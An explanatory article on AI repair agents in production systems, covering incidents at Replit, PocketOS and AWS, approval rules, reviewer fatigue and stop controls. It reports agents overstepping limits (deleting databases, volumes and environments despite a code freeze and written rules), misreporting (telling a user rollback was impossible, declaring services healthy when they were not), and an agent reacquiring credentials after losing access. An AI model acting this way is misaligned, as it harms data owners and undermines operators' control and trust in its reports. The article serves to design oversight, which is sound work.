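The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback couldn't restore it. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes, but the same passage refers to the "development environment", so it's unclear whether the live database was covered.

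If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data that he could still recover. A misleading dashboard put Crane in a similar position for two days. A repair loop shouldn't rely on the agent to report whether a rollback is possible. The supervisor can attempt one, and the owner can practise restoring a backup beforehand. Crane would have learned from practice that his own newest usable copy was three months old, though he still wouldn't have known about Railway's off-site copies, which were outside his control.

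### Kiro and the outage at AWS

The AWS incident is the closest to an attempted repair. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours in mid-December. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that in this outage and an earlier one, engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

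The newspaper's sources said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. A second person normally has to approve such changes, but in these cases the engineers didn't need that approval. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In its public reply, Amazon identifies the system as Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and says no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Nobody has reported lost data. Neither account explains how the engineers restored the service.

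Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Its reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both explanations can be true, because the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but Kiro did so because of its own plan. A fixed script with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but only if an engineer had written that step.

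The earlier outage is harder to establish because anonymous employees and Amazon give conflicting accounts, which an outsider can't resolve. The Financial Times linked it to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that the outage hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its reply that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". GeekWire noted that, according to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged the incident.

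Deleting and recreating a container is often a good fix when it holds no data, and the coding agents in SREGym often chose restarts. Out of habit, an agent may try the same fix on an environment that takes 13 hours to rebuild.

### Wrong advice at Amazon's online shop

Three months later, Amazon's retail website had a run of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four severe incidents in one week. In the longest, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. The newspaper reported that this reference was removed before the meeting.

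Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, the tool affected the live system only through the engineer's actions.

Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* describes an incident on 2 March, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times. The incident led to nearly 120,000 lost orders, and an internal review named Amazon's tool Q as one of the main contributors. Amazon doesn't say whether this was the incident with the wiki.

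NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important retail systems, under which engineers must get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* attributes some of the failures to a missing or bypassed rule that two people must authorise a change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial is consistent with the reports if the two reviews apply to every change, whether or not it involved AI.

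A repair agent that reads runbooks or notes on past incidents can make the same mistake as the tool that read the wiki, even without an attacker. At the booking site, a note from last year might still list port 8000 as the correct setting. The owner can reduce this risk by recording which version of the service each note applies to and using a hard-coded filter to withhold notes for other versions.

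### An outage without a language model

Automation caused outages long before it included language models. The Financial Times noted that both AWS incidents it described were far smaller than the October 2025 outage, which AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces to ordinary prewritten code.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's addresses, and three others, working independently, put the latest plan into effect. On the night of 19 October, two of these three interfered with each other:

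1. One program checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then began applying it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The second program applied a much newer plan to every address.
3. The first program finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second program, which was deleting outdated plans, deleted the old plan that was now in use.

The deletion left the main address empty, so programs could no longer connect. It also left the automation unable to apply further plans, so the automation couldn't repair the fault. Engineers had to step in, and they restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

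That morning, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, were also bringing new machines into service before the network settings had reached them. Health checks sometimes failed on working machines, and the automation responded by taking capacity out of use. Some customers' applications were left with too little capacity and had connection errors, which engineers ended by switching off the automatic response. The whole disruption, from first fault to last, went on for about fourteen and a half hours.

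Cursor apparently deleted the volume without checking what it held. The AWS program did check, but its information was out of date by the time it acted. A check immediately before the change would have helped in both cases. Afterwards, AWS could trace its failure step by step, switch off the automation worldwide and correct the code before using it again. Someone running an AI agent can't correct a model's guess in that way, and mostly has to limit what a bad guess can affect.

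AWS makes enormous use of automation that runs fixed code, so one large outage is weak evidence of how often such automation fails. The greater damage in October therefore doesn't show that fixed code is more dangerous.

### A collection of 188 cases

Cyera, a data security company, has tried to count incidents of this kind. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included incident databases, the security press and community forums. They used Claude to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system directly caused harm without an outside attacker.

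Cyera has a commercial interest in the result. Two months later it launched a product called Agent Guardian, which it promotes in a series of posts that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

The three main categories in the count add up to 218 cases, not 188. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference, but some cases may appear in more than one category. The examples include stranded robotaxis and trading agents that lost money, which have little to do with repairing software. According to the entry on PocketOS, some data was permanently lost, but Crane and Railway both contradict this.

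Even an accurate list couldn't show how often agents cause damage:

failure rate = harmful runs / all runs

Cyera counts only the harmful runs that became public, and nobody knows how many runs there were in total. The collection has 65 cases in which an agent deleted data or code. If one such deletion in ten became public, there would have been 650. That would be about one deletion per 15,000 tasks if agents carried out 10 million tasks in that time, or one per 1.5 million if they carried out a billion.

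Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. This trend is also hard to interpret, because if companies use agents ten times as much, incidents will grow about tenfold even if the agents are no less reliable. The collection is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. It includes 23 cases of damage that nobody could see at first, such as invented records, and cases like these are probably the ones most often missing from public reports.

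### The controls that failed

All three companies in the agent incidents had some protection against destructive changes, and so did AWS in October. The fixes in the last column come from Railway, Replit, Amazon and AWS.

| Incident | Protection in place | Why it didn't work | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent; a 48-hour delay on deletions in Railway's dashboard | The agent ignored the rules, and the API had no delay | The same 48-hour delay in the API |
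| Replit | A code freeze | The agent could still write to the live database | Separate databases for development and live use; work on a planning-only mode |
| AWS, December 2025 | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | The engineer's role was too broad | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
| AWS, October 2025 | A check that each plan is newer than the last | It ran once, at the start | Work on the timing fault and further checks; a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove |

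In the agent incidents, credentials or roles gave the agents far more power than their tasks needed. Even with a restricted account on the machine, the booking site's agent can delete the whole machine if it can read a file containing a token for the hosting company. The owner should search everything the agent can read for such tokens, move them out of its reach, and replace any that allow more than they need to.

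Backups also need to be kept where the agent can't delete them. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups because deleting the volume deleted them too, and it apparently recovered from copies that the agent's token couldn't erase. A backup in a separate account gives similar protection if the account's credentials are not on the agent's machine.

None of the agents had to wait before doing something drastic. A DevOps engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions. Agents that retry in a loop do run that risk, but at PocketOS a single request did all the damage, so limiting the number of attempts wouldn't have helped. A 48-hour delay would have helped if the agent couldn't cancel it and somebody noticed in time. The site would still have gone down, but Crane could have restored the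 volume himself.

Delaying deletion doesn't suit every repair. If the booking site fails because its disk is full, the agent may need to delete files to free space, but files that the system keeps for another 48 hours still take up space. The supervisor could move them to another disk first, as Stratus does, or let the agent delete files immediately, but only from folders the owner has marked as disposable, such as the cache.

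## Which repairs should a person approve, and can that person still take over?

The owner of a booking site has to decide which repairs can wait for a person's approval, and make sure that a person can still take control when a repair goes wrong. If every repair needs approval, a site that fails at night stays down until somebody wakes up, even when a restart would fix it. But an agent that never has to ask can delete bookings while everyone is asleep.

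### Should an agent answer the alert first?

Companies with a live service usually keep an engineer on call to answer alerts at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer first and call an engineer only for "something genuinely novel, with the evidence already assembled". He is building a company, polylane, on this premise.

Tane argues that engineers set alert thresholds high because each false alarm may wake someone, so they miss small warning signs. An agent could investigate all of these signs, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times, before they turn into an outage. He adds that agents now produce code faster than people can work out what broke.

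Waiting for a person's approval at night also delays repairs. According to DevSecOps Talks' *AI SRE and the End of 3 AM On-Call*, the alerting company ilert wants its agent to finish a diagnosis in three to four minutes, about as long as an engineer needs to notice the alert and get up. If the engineer then takes 15 minutes to log in, read the evidence and decide, users wait 15 minutes longer than if the agent had started the repair at once.

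Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to fix many failures, but he worries about complex failures that an agent can't handle but tries to fix anyway, making them worse. Engineers would then come in late and have to untangle the original fault from the agent's changes. They may also have to fight agents that are still making changes.

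Hochstein's argument rests on Ashby's law, a principle from control theory that a control system must itself be complex to handle many different conditions. People find complex systems harder to predict, and he doubts that better models will help, because more capable agents may behave less like people. His argument is a forecast, since he has no example of a repair agent causing such an incident. However, ordinary automation has caused similar trouble. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers ended some of the errors only by switching off an automatic response.

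The two agree about routine failures but disagree about whether an agent will recognize a failure it can't fix. The test results favour Hochstein on this point. In Incident-Arena, agents often declared success while the service was still unhealthy, and an agent that makes this mistake has no reason to call a person.

Tane's advice is more cautious than his title. He suggests giving an agent read-only access to investigate one noisy alert that everyone ignores, having it post its findings, and counting how often over two weeks the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. He also wants most investigations to end in a pull request that an engineer accepts or rejects. But such an alert mostly produces easy cases, so good results over two weeks would reveal little about the rare failure that Hochstein has in mind.

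Agents can save time without making any changes. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that showing Google's on-call engineers a likely cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. Dashboards that collect the evidence for each incident cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. Anthropic lets Claude respond first when the company's own builds and deployments fail, but the starter kit in its *Claude on call* sets up a read-only agent.

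### What Azure's and AWS's agents may do alone

Microsoft and AWS both sell repair agents for their clouds, with different rules on approval. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, Azure SRE Agent proposes each infrastructure change and waits for approval in Review mode, but makes the change immediately in Autonomous mode. A new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, which sets how the agent handles a type of alert, starts in Autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so an owner who keeps the default in a plan for those incidents is going against Microsoft's advice.

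According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, agents start with read access, so the default matters only after the owner grants write access. The agent also won't run any delete command or modify a resource that has a read-only lock.

Mehta, a Microsoft engineering manager, writes in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026) that every change in production currently needs human approval. This conflicts with the documented default for response plans, although he may be describing how Microsoft itself runs the agent.

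Review mode requires approval for infrastructure changes but not for emails or chat messages, so it wouldn't stop an agent from telling 40 customers that their bookings had failed. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that owners can add for each tool. An "ask" rule pauses the agent in Review mode, but Autonomous mode approves the request automatically. Only administrators can press the Approve button, but any user can add an "allow" rule that skips approval for one conversation, so a user could apparently let the agent act without an administrator's approval.

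Until 25 August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate and open tickets but could not change anything. Takayama (2026) tested the new version three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The owner has to register a role and switch the feature on, and a person then has to approve each change. The agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation.

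In Takayama's first test, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent planned to add the rule but couldn't, because AWS's list of supported actions didn't include that operation. In the second test, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the owner grants more | Reads only | Reads and opens tickets |
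| Infrastructure changes | Waits in Review mode, acts alone in Autonomous mode | Waits for approval every time |
| Default for an incident response plan | Autonomous | Approval |
| Deletions | Refuses | Refuses, even with approval |
| Changes to access permissions | Possible if its own account has the right | The standard role excludes identity services |

Google's internal agent, AI Operator, falls between the two. It repairs minor incidents alone but waits for approval on critical operations. Its control system also accounts for timing, because diverting traffic from a group of machines is usually low-risk but can be dangerous at peak hours. If the risk is unusually high, the system changes a request to act alone into a request for approval.

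### When is it worth waiting for approval?

Approval delays every repair and prevents harm only when the repair is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the harm is measured in minutes of outage, the agent should act alone when

W > (1 − p) × c × H

Here W is the delay approval adds, p is the chance the repair is right, c is the share of wrong repairs the reviewer would stop, and H is the extra outage a wrong repair causes. Suppose approval takes 20 minutes at night, 75% of repairs are right, and the reviewer stops 80% of the wrong ones. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × H, so waiting for approval shortens the outage on average only if a wrong repair would add more than 100 minutes.

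A useless restart wastes perhaps two minutes, so the agent should try it without asking. A rebuild that takes 13 hours, as one did at AWS, should wait for a person's approval. The threshold for requiring approval is a wrong repair that would lose 100 minutes. If a careless reviewer stops only 14% of wrong repairs, the threshold rises to about nine and a half hours, because her approval mostly adds delay.

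The formula doesn't work for harm that uptime can't make up for, such as lost bookings or leaked passwords. For such harm, the owner needs a rule based on whether the repair can be undone. The table below combines that test with the number of users at risk, the evidence for the diagnosis and the harm delay could cause.

| Can the loop undo it? | Who suffers if it is wrong? | Diagnosis | Cost of delay | Decision |
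|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and someone has tested the undo | Only users who are already without service | Any | Any | Act, then report |
| Yes, and someone has tested the undo | Other users too | A separate check supports it | High | Act, and call a person at the same time |
| Yes, and someone has tested the undo | Other users too | A separate check supports it | Low | Ask first |
| Yes, and someone has tested the undo | Other users too | Nothing but the agent's opinion | Any | Ask first |
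| No, or only in part | Anyone | Any | Any | Ask first, and meanwhile limit the harm in ways the loop can undo |

The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to the diagnosis column. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked language models how sure they were of each proposed action. The models' answers separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of the answers were in the highest of ten confidence bands. The models couldn't see the changes that had made some actions unsafe, so better calibration alone wouldn't have helped much. At the booking site, a configuration test that rejects line 12 of the old file and accepts the new file is better evidence than the agent's confidence.

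Applied to the booking site, the table gives different answers for repairs of the same type:

| Repair | What undo restores | Who suffers if it is wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the crashed site | There is nothing to undo | Nobody new | Act, up to a limit |
| Restart a database that other services share | Not the work it interrupts | Users of those services | Ask first |
| Correct the port while the site is down | The old file | Nobody new | Act once the configuration test passes |
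| Edit the discount while the site is running | The old file, but not the bookings made at wrong prices | Customers | Ask first |
| Give the site's account access to more files | The old permissions, but not data that someone has copied | Anyone whose data is in the files | Ask first |
| Delete the cache | The site rebuilds it | Nobody, apart from slower pages | Act |
| Delete unfinished bookings | Only what is in a backup | The guests concerned | Ask first, then delay the deletion |

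Changes to permissions need particular care because a health check can't detect the harm, as with OpenClaw's sandbox policy. The table is more lenient than Azure and AWS only about deleting the cache, since their agents would leave a full disk for a person to clear.

Microsoft developed a similar rule after its own agent made a mistake. Mehta describes an agent that had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory and shut the machine down anyway. Microsoft is now building a guard outside the agent that scores each operation, its target and the evidence for it, and sends doubtful cases to a person. Mehta describes the guard as the least settled part of the design.

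### Why a person may approve a bad repair

A reviewer who gets many requests stops reading them closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an Anthropic test described by the software vendor Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the test to support a new default with fewer prompts. The test involved coding, not repair, and on-call engineers see fewer prompts, though they may be half asleep when they read them.

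Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read a whole plan more carefully than a single command. A repair loop could therefore require a single approval, after showing the person the full script, the expected result and how to undo it. The approval should cover only that exact script, because an agent that can depart from it afterwards is effectively acting without approval.

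Even a careful reviewer may be unable to check what she reads. In an example from Microsoft, an agent responds to an alert at 3:47 a.m. It reports that memory use has reached 94%, that nobody has released a new version, and that a restart solved the same problem before, then shows Approve and Deny buttons. All of this information comes from the agent, so an engineer who reads only the message can judge whether the argument is consistent but not whether it is true. Google's alert summaries link each finding to its source data, so an engineer can check the finding that matters.

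People also lose the skill to judge a repair. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the tasks that designers couldn't automate. Operators who only monitor a system get less practice, yet they have to take over in unusual situations that require more skill than normal. A reliable repair agent would make this worse, because months might pass between the failures that need a person.

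Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. That may be right for routine repairs at Google's size, but their design still needs people who can run the system by hand, because it sends unfamiliar failures to a person and gives engineers an emergency stop for catastrophic outages. They offer no data on how well engineers keep that ability.

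An owner can preserve some of their engineers' repair skill by having them handle a share of the ordinary failures and practise on a test copy of the service with the agent switched off. This reduces uptime somewhat and makes on-call work less pleasant, which is probably why many teams will skip it.

### What if the system changes before the repair runs?

Suppose the agent proposes at 3:10 to restore yesterday's configuration file. At 3:25 a colleague corrects the port by hand, and the site works again. If the engineer approves the proposal at 3:40, the repair will undo the colleague's fix. As *ApprovalAction* describes, AWS ties each approval to one paused command. This prevents the agent from substituting another command but doesn't show whether the original command still makes sense.

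Fixed code can recheck the system just before it acts, but it needs to know which changes matter. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of check, which they call guards:

1. A global guard stops the action if anything in the system has changed.
2. A version guard stops it if the record that the action would modify has changed.
3. A condition guard stops it only if one of the facts that made the action safe is no longer true.

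At the booking site, the colleague's correction should stop the repair. If he had only added a comment to the file, the version guard would also stop the repair, but a condition guard would let it run as long as line 12 still read 80800 and the site was still down.

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations on a real database, such as restarting a failed job, granting a role and deleting an unused file. A second program changed the data just before each operation took effect. Some of its changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless.

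| Method | Unsafe actions, all trials | Safe completions, all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then act separately | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Global guard | 0% | 29.0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 38.1% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |

Checking first and then acting in a separate step did no better than not checking, because the test deliberately placed each change between the two steps. When changes came at random times, this method was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts. The gap between the steps is tiny if code runs both, but it can be half an hour if the check is a person's approval.

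A condition guard checks only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that the list didn't cover, such as a file that another job had started to use or an expired approval. The condition guard missed all five in every trial. The version guard stopped three and missed the two in which the change was in a different table. A careful owner could use a version guard for deletions and permissions, where a needless block does little harm, and a condition guard for urgent repairs.

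Adding the missing condition wasn't always enough. If another program was recording its use of a file while the agent was deleting it, the condition check read old data and the deletion still went ahead. These wrong deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

The system's own code, rather than the model, should also record the version that the agent saw. When the guard relied on the version number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 44% of its proposals, and some of those wrong numbers happened to match the new version. When the system recorded the number, no unsafe changes got through.

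The explanation after a block matters too. In 1,839 cases where no retry was safe, Zheng and colleagues varied what the models learned:

| What the model learned after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the current value | 1.6% |

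The guard would have stopped these retries anyway, but each one takes time during an outage. All the models were small enough to run on a single machine, so the strongest current models may retry less. The ranking of the guards comes from scripted actions, so it doesn't depend on the model.

When a repair needs a person's approval, the guard should recheck the facts the person relied on, and the approval should expire. If the site is already back up when the person presses Approve, the loop should drop the repair and tell them why.

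### How a person takes over

The first requirement is a stop control that the agent can't undo. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable the account that an agent uses on the company's cloud.

Revoking one credential may not be enough to stop an agent. Mehta reports that an early version of Microsoft's agent lost access to GitHub when its token expired. The agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use. It wasn't resisting anyone, because nobody had told it to stop, but the same behaviour would defeat a stop control that only revokes a token. The supervisor should also block the agent's commands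 and network access.

A stop can also leave a change half finished. The supervisor should normally let the current command finish or time out, then block the next one. It should interrupt a deletion immediately, although a request that another company's system has already accepted may still go through.

Next, the person and the agent must not act at the same time. The lock in Stratus covers only its own agents. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a method that also handles an agent that hasn't learned that it lost control. Each handover gets a new number, and the system rejects any command that carries an old one. In the notation used earlier:

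```
F  when a person takes over:
F      add 1 to the control number
F      let the current command end or time out
F      show the person every change since the failure
F  when the agent submits a command:
F      if its control number is out of date, reject it
```

If the agent started under number 7 and the engineer took over under number 8, a delayed restart command from the agent still carries number 7, so the supervisor ignores it. This works only if all the agent's commands pass through the supervisor. Other automation needs the same check, or a nightly update may restart the service while the engineer is working on it.

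The supervisor should count the agent's attempts, since a new agent session might otherwise restart the count at zero. A low limit makes sense because repeated attempts are a sign that the diagnosis may be wrong. In SREGym, Stratus made twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one.

The engineer then needs a complete record of the agent's changes, in order, with the old values. AWS keeps a journal of its agent's reasoning and actions that the agent can't alter afterwards. Google's AI Operator posts its whole investigation when it hands over an incident. Sharing the investigation saves time, but it can pass a wrong diagnosis to the engineer. The record should therefore list the changes and the raw evidence before the agent's explanation.

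Where possible, the loop should undo the agent's failed changes before handing over to the engineer. She then faces only the original fault, which would remove much of the difficulty that Hochstein predicts. This won't help with changes that can't be undone, and the engineer may prefer to keep a repair that has restored part of the service.

Finally, the loop has to call the engineer while she still has options. Suppose the site fails at 3:00, each repair attempt takes 10 minutes, and she needs 20 minutes to be ready. If the loop calls her after three failed attempts, she starts at 3:50. If it calls after the first, she starts at 3:30, just as the third attempt ends. With an agent that repairs 60% of failures on the first attempt, Tane's engineers would still sleep through most failures.

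Code written in advance should hand the problem to an engineer whenever a repair attempt fails, because the agent may not recognise that it is stuck. That code should also keep available what the engineer will need, such as the last good configuration, free disk space and a working alert channel.

Jarmak warns that a review step may record a rejection without preventing the action, and recommends testing such controls by experiment. For the booking site, the owner could start a long repair on a test copy, press stop halfway through, and watch for an hour to see whether anything else changes.
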